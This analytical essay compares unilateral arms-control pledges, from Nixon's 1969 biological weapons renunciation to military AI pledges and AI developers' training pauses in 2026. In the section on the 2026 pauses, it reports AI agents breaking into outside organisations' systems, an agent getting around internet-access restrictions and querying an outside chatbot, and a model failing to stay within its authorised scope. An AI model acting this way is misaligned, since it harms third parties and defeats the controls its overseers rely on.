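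The Conference on Disarmament set up five discussion groups again in 2025, but they could not agree on substantive reports, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Disarmament Machinery* (2025). In May 2026 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames several countries, including nuclear powers that resisted serious talks on disarmament. China's ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, said in *Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian* that a cut-off treaty must have "the universal participation of all key stakeholders". Under that condition, Pakistan's refusal is enough to leave China without any voluntary or legal limit on production.

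## Pledges on other weapons, from biological arms in 1969 to anti-satellite tests

Biological laboratories are even harder to judge from outside than enrichment plants, because equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon nevertheless renounced American biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. In April 1972 the two countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a massive expansion of its programme.

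### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

Nixon's decision followed a policy review that his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered in May 1969. The defense secretary had already written that he was worried about the American chemical and biological programmes and how the public saw them. Critics were protesting against the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, outdoor nerve agent tests and the dumping of chemical weapons at sea.

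The president's scientific advisers reported that biological weapons acted slowly, were unreliable in the field and did not keep well in storage. Bidgood and Revill point out that Army tests had been more encouraging, but the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal to retaliate with. There was also concern that many other states could acquire biological weapons fairly easily. In November the National Security Council judged that the "military retaliatory value" of biological weapons was "not great". It favoured ending the offensive biological programme but keeping chemical weapons.

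Nixon accepted this advice. He renounced biological weapons that kill or incapacitate, limited research to defence and asked the Defense Department how to dispose of the stocks. He also supported the principles of a British draft treaty banning biological weapons. His government does not seem to have discussed the announcement with Moscow beforehand.

The United States gave up little of military value, but it carried out the pledge in ways that would have taken time to undo. American and foreign journalists watched the disposal of the weapons between 1970 and 1972 (Zilinskas, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, 2016). In January 1971 the White House announced that the biological warfare plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, would become a centre for toxicological research. On 18 October, according to a list of files at the Nixon Library (2023), the president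 went to Fort Detrick in Maryland to announce that its laboratories would switch to cancer research. Nixon told his audience that the new work might one day help people all over the world.

In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, and three other officials visited former army weapons laboratories that the National Cancer Institute was taking over. The visit was an early attempt at demonstrative verification. A reporter for *Science* noted that the conversion had hardly begun, and Petrovsky complained about the "superficiality" of the visit.

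### The treaty of 1972 and the secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had long insisted on negotiating about chemical and biological weapons together. American diplomats saw signs of a change in August 1970, and by the end of March 1971 Moscow had submitted its own draft of a separate treaty on biological weapons. On 5 August 1971 the superpowers put forward identical texts of what became the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or keep such weapons. They had dropped the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification, according to Leitenberg's testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

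Nixon's pledge made a treaty easier to reach, because the United States no longer had a biological arsenal to protect. But Britain had suggested a separate treaty in 1968, before Nixon took office, and both superpowers seem to have hoped that an easy agreement would help their more important talks on nuclear missiles.

At the end of 1971, under Leonid Brezhnev, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved expanding the Soviet biological weapons programme. The programme became illegal in March 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Leitenberg counts between 40 and 50 facilities for research, development and production, along with a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven plants could begin producing agents within a year of an order, and together they could have made thousands of tons. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, published by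 the Federation of American Scientists, describes the programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

Zilinskas traces the decision partly to the ambitions of Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was falling behind the West in genetic engineering, and Ovchinnikov seems to have seen the armed forces as the quickest source of money. He is thought to have warned the leadership that the Pentagon would use the new techniques to create deadlier germs. In one story, possibly apocryphal, he said the party would not pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon. The General Staff, which had the decisive say, also worried about American superiority in missiles and the danger of war with China.

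Soviet distrust of Nixon's pledge contributed too. KGB officers told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some Soviet officials believed that the Americans had moved the work to universities and companies, and touring a former weapons plant could not disprove this.

For a time, American agencies encouraged this belief. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the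 convention. The party documents he cites never mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and are weak evidence of what Soviet leaders believed in 1971.

Petrovsky's visit could not have influenced the decision either, because it came more than six months after the Central Committee had approved the expansion. An earlier, more thorough tour might have impressed some officials, but Sergei Rogov, a Russian specialist on the United States, later said the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them.

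Western governments learned much more about the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet weapons institute, defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government up to 15 times to close the programme. Gorbachev knew about it but denied that it existed. Ken Alibek defected in the autumn of 1992, according to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland. He had been a deputy director of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that ran much of the work.

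Boris Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992 and agreed that September to give the United States and Britain access to military biological facilities. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

This is the clearest case of a unilateral pledge that led to a treaty but not to compliance. The American demonstration could show at most that the United States had disarmed. Neither it nor the convention gave American officials a way to find out what the Soviet Union was doing.

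### The parallel nuclear cuts of 1991 and 1992

In August 1991 Communist hardliners held Gorbachev captive for three days, and American officials worried about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. President George H. W. Bush was especially concerned about tactical weapons, shorter-range nuclear weapons such as artillery shells and mines. Negotiating a treaty to limit them could have taken years, and the Soviet Union was already breaking up.

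On 27 September Bush announced a series of cuts on television. He promised to make them whatever Moscow did, but invited it to take similar steps. Gorbachev replied on 5 October. These were their main commitments:

| Weapons | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical weapons of ground forces | Destroy them all | Destroy artillery shells, warheads for tactical missiles and mines; store air-defence warheads and destroy some |
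| Tactical weapons of the navy | Remove them from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based aircraft; destroy many and store the rest | Remove them from ships and submarines, store them with those for land-based aircraft, and destroy some |
| Bombers | Take them off alert | Take them off alert and store their weapons |
| Long-range missiles | Take off alert those due for removal under a treaty signed in July; cancel two mobile missile programmes | Take 503 off alert; stop developing a small mobile missile; retire three more missile submarines |

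Gorbachev did not take up Bush's proposal to stop developing land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but he added offers of his own, including deeper cuts in long-range weapons and the one-year testing moratorium. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, and Yeltsin followed the next day.

Neither government gave up much that it badly wanted. The US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships, and some NATO members wanted the ground-based weapons out of Europe. Bush also needed to reduce a budget deficit of about $200 billion. Many senior officials in Moscow doubted that the American offer was genuine, but the Soviet economy was in crisis. One official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. The Soviet leadership also considered scrapping all its nuclear bombers, but the defence minister, a former air force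 officer, refused.

The withdrawals were quick. By May 1992 Russia had brought tactical warheads back from the other former Soviet republics, and in July Bush announced that the United States had finished withdrawing its ground-launched and naval tactical weapons from abroad and from its ships. Bidgood and Revill also credit the initiatives with helping to prepare for a further treaty on long-range weapons and for American assistance in securing Russian warheads.

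Later, American officials doubted that Russia had destroyed everything it had promised to. When a State Department official raised this in 2004, Russia's foreign ministry replied that the cuts had been a gesture of goodwill rather than an obligation. Neither side had declared how many tactical weapons it had at the start or agreed to let the other inspect their destruction, and satellites cannot count the warheads inside a storage bunker.

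Vague wording also made compliance with some pledges hard to judge. Gorbachev promised to destroy all nuclear artillery shells, so a single shell in service would be evidence of a breach. But he promised to destroy only "some" of the naval weapons, so even an inspector who could count them all would not know how many Russia was allowed to keep. No treaty yet limits tactical nuclear weapons.

### Russia's missile moratorium, 2019 to 2025

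The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. On 1 February 2019 the United States announced that it was withdrawing because Russia had broken the treaty with a cruise missile called the 9M729. The next day Vladimir Putin said that Russia would not deploy missiles in the banned range in any region until the United States deployed them there. The promise did not cover development, and Putin openly discussed the possibility that Russia would build such weapons.

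In September 2019 Putin explained his offer in letters to several dozen leaders. In October 2020 he added that there were no 9M729 missiles in European Russia and that he was ready for mutual inspections. NATO had dismissed the original offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the missile. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian analyst who contributed to Bidgood and Revill's study, writes that Washington showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022. Russia had put the missile on display for foreign officials in January 2019, but a static display proves little about a missile's range.

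On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry declared the moratorium over. By then the United States had developed missiles in the same range and deployed some of them temporarily.

Stefanovich argues that the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat. He says Russia made no deployments "of any meaningful scale" between 2019 and the middle of 2025, although he acknowledges the counterargument that it lacked the capacity to build the missiles. If NATO was right about the 9M729, Russia was in breach from the day it made the promise.

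Later events do not settle the matter. In October 2025 Ukraine said that Russia was using the 9M729 against it. If so, Russia probably had missiles ready when the moratorium ended, so production problems are a less likely explanation for its earlier restraint. But Russia would probably also have had missiles ready if NATO's accusation were true. Inspections might have shown who was right, and by not taking up Putin's offer, the United States and its allies lost an easy way to find out.

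On 21 November 2024, during the moratorium, Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The moratorium covered only deployment, though Cleobury describes the Russian proposal as a moratorium on developing such missiles and suggests that the strike might not have happened if Washington had accepted it. Stefanovich counts the strike as a test launch and dates the first deployment to December 2025, in Belarus. On that reading, Russia could develop the missile and fire it in war without breaking its promise. The INF Treaty had banned even flight tests, so the moratorium preserved only a small part of its prohibitions.

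### Keeping to the New START limits

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired in February 2026. The previous September, Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year. In March, Stefanovich wrote that both governments seemed to be keeping to the limits "somewhat informally".

Compliance with the informal arrangement is hard to confirm. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile, and inspectors had not visited the bases since 2020. Either country could load stored warheads onto missiles it already had, and outsiders might not notice at first that the arrangement had ended. The arrangement is also easy to maintain for a year, since neither government has to dismantle anything.

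### The American pledge on anti-satellite tests

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile launches from the Earth's surface and destroys a satellite by hitting it. The fragments can stay in orbit for years and damage other satellites. China destroyed one of its own satellites this way in 2007, as did the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in November 2021.

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out further destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. A breach would be obvious, because radars around the world track the debris. But the promise still allows the United States to keep such missiles, fire them at an empty point in space and develop other ways to disable satellites, such as jamming. Since the United States had already shown that it could destroy a satellite, it gave up less than a country that had never tried would give up by making the same promise.

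In December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 77/41, which called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to nine with nine abstentions. Russia and China voted against and India abstained. At least 37 states have made the commitment themselves, including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and every member of the European Union. Most of them have no such missile, so their pledges strengthen a norm without cancelling any tests.

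Sarah Erickson, another contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, sees the number of participants as a strength. She reports that 54 companies from 17 countries have endorsed the commitment and that Italy suggested in 2025 that states consider making it legally binding. But she notes that its supporters have secured only one General Assembly resolution. Russia has presented its own initiative, a promise not to be the first to place weapons in space, every year since 2014. Two more states joined that initiative in 2025.

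Cleobury believes that no country opposes a halt to destructive tests in principle and that some have held back because the idea is American. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, similarly argues in the UNIDIR study that Moscow and Beijing now resist sensible proposals from Washington that they might accept from someone else. He recommends that governments in the Global South take the lead.

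Rivalry probably explains part of Russia and China's refusal, but they also have substantive reasons. Since 2008 they have proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space, which the United States has rejected. The American pledge addresses the debris from one kind of weapon but does not cover the space-based weapons that their treaty would ban. The pledge would also restrict missiles that could threaten the satellites that American forces rely on heavily. A Brazilian or Indonesian sponsor could make the proposal less awkward for Russia and China to accept, but would not change those interests.

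### When rivals reciprocate

Bidgood and Revill compared the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, Gorbachev's nuclear testing moratorium of 1985 and the nuclear cuts of 1991. They suggest that a rival is more likely to reciprocate when weapons programmes on both sides have levelled off and some trust already exists. They also advise telling the rival privately before announcing a pledge. The table compares their three cases and the later pledges on these points.

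| Pledge | Had programmes levelled off? | Was there much trust? | Did the rival hear privately first? | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Only the American one | No | Apparently not | A treaty, but secret expansion |
| Soviet testing halt, 1985 | Only the Soviet one | No | Yes, a day before | No halt |
| Nuclear cuts, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Yes, hours before | Parallel cuts |
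| Russian missile moratorium, 2019 | No | No | No clear evidence | No matching pledge |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | No | No | No clear evidence | No Russian or Chinese pledge |
| New START limits, 2025 | No | No | No clear evidence | Apparently observed |

The missile moratorium fits the suggestion well. Both countries wanted new missiles, the United States partly because it was worried about China, which had never been a party to the INF Treaty. Russia was offering restraint on the same weapons it was accused of deploying illegally. Putin sent his letters seven months after his public announcement, but sending them earlier would hardly have overcome these problems.

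The anti-satellite pledge also fits, although Bidgood and Revill think unilateral steps may have better prospects in space than in nuclear arms. The pledge came only five months after the Russian test and two months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

The evidence that private notice helps is weak. In 1991 an American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in the morning, Bush telephoned him later that day, and Bush gave his television address in the evening. Reagan had more warning of the Soviet moratorium in 1985 and still refused to join it. Bush's call may have helped, but Gorbachev probably responded well because he already trusted Bush and wanted cuts too.

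The New START limits are harder to explain because the United States and Russia seem to have kept to them, at least in the first weeks, even though both were modernising their nuclear forces, they distrusted each other, and Putin made his offer at a meeting whose record the Kremlin published. Schelling's account of tacit restraint explains this better, since each government could expect the other to match any increase. Two states may therefore need less trust to preserve an existing limit than to begin a new one.

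Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that three American and Soviet cases cannot support general rules. Only the 1991 cuts brought a prompt, matching response. By then, both countries had finished their main modernisation programmes, their leaders were on good terms, and the Soviet government was desperate to save money. The case cannot show which of these mattered most.

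## What states and developers have pledged on AI, 2012 to 2026

Governments have made public pledges about military AI since 2012, even though no sensor can show whether an officer or a computer program chose a target, whereas radar can track the debris from a destroyed satellite. None of the main pledges suspended anything the government concerned was known to be doing. The nearest equivalent to a moratorium came in 2026, when private developers stopped some of their own training, usually for a few weeks.

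### The American directive on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2012 the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them.

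The directive lets the armed forces use a weapon that passes the review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Some weapons need no special review, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against a sudden missile attack. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and American diplomats have told other governments that human judgement does not require a person to control the weapon by hand. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against lethal fully autonomous weapons, argued in 2013 that the directive amounted to the world's first moratorium on them, and news reports have often called it a ban.

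The department revised the directive in January 2023 but kept the same standard. The directive is an instruction to the department's own staff, and rivals cannot see which weapons the reviewers have approved. A defence secretary can rewrite it, though American law requires him to tell Congress. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who holds the post under its new title, secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Hegseth can build this command without breaking the directive, which the department never meant as a ban on American autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in the armed forces, but Frudd reports that neither has passed.

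### Human control of nuclear weapons

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. They described this as long-standing policy.

The word "informing" could make the promise broad. Before a president decides whether to launch, analysts have to judge whether radar and satellite data show a real attack. If software made that judgment without a person checking it, a human could still give the order, but based on a software error. The three governments did not list the actions they considered critical, so each can decide how much analysis to automate.

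The pledge has outlasted changes of government in Washington and London. In December 2024 Congress adopted a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A later president could not cancel that policy with a statement, but could ask Congress to change it.

China had not joined the three governments. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". Their wording covers the decision but not the actions that inform it. Neither country was known to be planning to let a machine order a launch, so both probably gave up little by making the affirmation. It did give other governments a standard that China had publicly accepted. The two presidents arranged no way to check compliance, and Russia was not a party.

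### The Political Declaration and the summits

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It reissued the text that November with the support of other governments, and 58 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They include Britain, France, Germany, Israel and Japan, but not Russia, China or India.

Under the declaration, states should test military AI thoroughly, train the people who use it and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The American armed forces already had policies on all these points. American drafters removed a sentence on human control of nuclear decisions from the February draft before other states endorsed the text. Donald Trump's administration does not seem to have withdrawn from the declaration, but it has since declined to sign a similar text.

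That text came from a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported a general call for responsible use at The Hague in February 2023. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts had not invited Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed text, which restored the sentence on nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

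Support fell as the texts became more specific. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at UNIDIR, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each wanted limits but feared falling behind. That explains reluctance to accept an actual restriction better than reluctance to endorse the A Coruña principles, which would not have required the United States to give up any weapon. Poor relations between Washington and its European allies may also have contributed.

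### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

China told United Nations talks in Geneva in April 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped once started and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Commanders would have little use for a weapon they could not stop, so the proposed ban would leave China free to use almost any autonomous weapon it might want.

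China has tended to sign broad statements on AI and to avoid detailed military texts sponsored by American allies. In Paris in February 2025, it signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain rejected. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Asked in November about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries, the foreign ministry replied that governments should not form closed and exclusive groups, according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

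### The American-Chinese dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under Biden. Negotiators discussed AI again during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next exchange was due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

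The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese statements have continued to call it artificial intelligence.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in New York on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments then set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. It counts the September talks, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, as the first round. It is not yet confirmed that the November round went ahead.

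The dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures. Like the emergency hotline of 1963, the channel could prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither measure requires either government to stop building or using anything. Abiri (2026) suggested in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

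### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no major operation should be "launched" without a human involved.

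If the agreement covered any military decision, a person would have to take part whenever a drone picked a target. If it covered only the launch of a major operation, a general could approve an offensive and let machines choose every target in it. This narrower version would restate existing practice, since no army is known to start a war without a human order.

The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems.

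In 1974 the International Court of Justice treated French officials' public remarks as binding, but those officials were describing their own government's policy. Bessent was describing both his government's position and what the Chinese president had accepted. He also gave three versions in one interview, which hardly meets the International Law Commission's requirement for clear and specific terms.

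Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An observer would also need to know what counts as human involvement. If a system proposes 120 targets an hour and one officer has to approve them all, he has 30 seconds for each, enough to press a button but probably not to check the evidence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An agreement that only requires a person to be present would not prevent that reliance.

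Trump has not consistently supported further limits. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, The Straits Times reports. After the Shenzhen meeting he said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He also told a reporter that they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the cost of trillions of dollars, according to Frudd. Yet he has said the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

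China promised more cooperation on AI at Shenzhen even though the United States had tightened its chip controls days before, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The new rules restrict remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies could otherwise rent in foreign data centres. Bessent argued that the military agreement had nothing to do with this competition. His claim is easier to defend if the agreement does not limit the weapons either side can build.

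The table compares the governments' main pledges, all of which are open-ended and at most politically binding on other states' behalf.

| Pledge | Scope | Conditions | Could a rival see a breach? | What a reversal would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American directive, 2012 and 2023 | Design and approval of autonomous weapons | Officials can waive the review | Rarely | A new directive |
| American, British and French statement, 2022 | Actions critical to nuclear decisions | None stated | No | Changes to nuclear command systems |
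| Political Declaration, 2023 | Testing, training and supervision of military AI | None stated | Rarely | A change of policy |
| Biden-Xi affirmation, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None stated | No | Changes to nuclear command systems |
| Trump-Xi understanding, 2026 | "Major" military operations, undefined | None published | Hardly ever | Little, since no text exists to withdraw |

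### Companies that promised to refrain

In June 2018, after staff protested against a contract to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to design AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, when it had stronger commercial and political reasons to work with armed forces. It cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, removed a general ban on military use from its terms in January 2024. Both companies could reverse their policies by editing a web page.

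Other promises concerned the development of AI itself. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to set limits on the risk they would accept from their models. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those limits. Each company defined its own limits, so it could comply without ever stopping work.

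Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had made a similar pledge in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The pause did not depend on what competitors did, although later versions of the policy allowed the company to relax some safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it added safeguards when it released the model.

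On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy. Under the new one, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace.

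That argument has some force, since a pause by one company would not stop the others from building equally dangerous models. But the new condition removes the pledge when competition is closest, which is when a developer is most tempted to neglect safety. Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant. If every developer adopted the same rule and none had a significant lead, none would have to stop.

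### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents with its own models. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. The pause covered work to prepare its latest models for release and lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

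These pauses stopped work that OpenAI would otherwise have done, so they meet the definition of a moratorium better than anything governments have pledged on AI. But they were narrow and brief, and OpenAI chose their scope and decided when its new safeguards were good enough. Outsiders learned of the pauses from OpenAI and had no independent way to confirm which computers had stopped. OpenAI did not ask rivals to match the pauses, so they were not an attempt to start the kind of exchange of concessions Osgood recommended.

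Anthropic also paused some work that summer. In July it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended riskier forms of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Each company had its own accidents to respond to, so the similar timing does not show that Anthropic was reciprocating.

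OpenAI's pause in September was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference with tool use means running a finished model that can operate other software. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that probed American government websites during the summer.

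OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It is unclear when it did so, or whether all the work restarted together. Later that month it shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A developer that shelves a release can still train a better model.

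### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate the speed of its progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. This is consistent with its decision in February, because a company can admit evaluators without falling behind its competitors.

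Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). His promise is the clearest example so far of one AI developer reciprocating another's pledge, though it concerned observation rather than a halt. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but did not commit his company to anything in that message. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

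Evaluators inside a company could make a later pause easier to believe, because they could see whether training had stopped and, if their contracts allowed it, publish what they found. If the company chose the evaluators and controlled their access, this would still be a form of demonstrative verification.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. OpenAI already had a board committee on safety, and the leading developers already had internal rules for testing dangerous models. The external auditor could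 change more than the other two promises, depending on what the companies let it see. The published terms do not require any of the six to pause.

Company leaders have continued to warn about AI since then. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay arguing that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. VOA reports that he urged researchers to depart from the "default path", and that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. VOA reports no commitment by Meta to stop any of its own work.

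## Whether the nuclear precedent fits AI

Several proposals to suspend work on AI are modelled on the moratoria used in nuclear arms control. The testing moratoria stopped easily detected explosions by a few governments, most of which had already completed their highest-priority tests. Most work on advanced AI is done by private companies whose programmes are still growing, in buildings that don't reveal from the outside what the computers are doing.

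### Proposals for AI moratoria

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked every state to declare a national moratorium on lethal autonomous robots. The moratorium would cover testing, production, transfer and use, and last until governments agreed on an international framework. The major military powers did not adopt his proposal.

Cleobury revived the proposal in 2024. If United Nations talks on autonomous weapons fail, he wants states to promise individually not to develop weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. Each state could choose its own wording, which would avoid the long argument over definitions, though he concedes that differently worded pledges would carry less weight. A bigger difficulty is that each state would also decide whether its own weapons comply. Few governments admit to building illegal weapons, so the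 pledge might not rule out any weapon they want.

Writing for the European Leadership Network, a research group, Saltini called for all nine nuclear-armed states to keep neural networks out of critical nuclear command systems. The AI already in these systems follows written rules, whereas a neural network learns patterns from examples, and its designers often cannot explain a particular result. Since there are few real missile launches to learn from, a network for detecting attacks would train largely on artificial data and might mistake unusual weather for missiles. Saltini's moratorium would last until states agreed on strict criteria for using the networks or the networks became much more reliable and easier to interpret.

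Saltini cites the American halt to nuclear testing in 1992 as a precedent, because it pushed the laboratories towards computer simulation and made it easier for the United States to support a test ban. But seismometers would have recorded a breach of that halt, while nobody outside a command centre would notice a new neural network inside it. She also describes governments as still investigating the technology, so many of them would be promising never to start using it.

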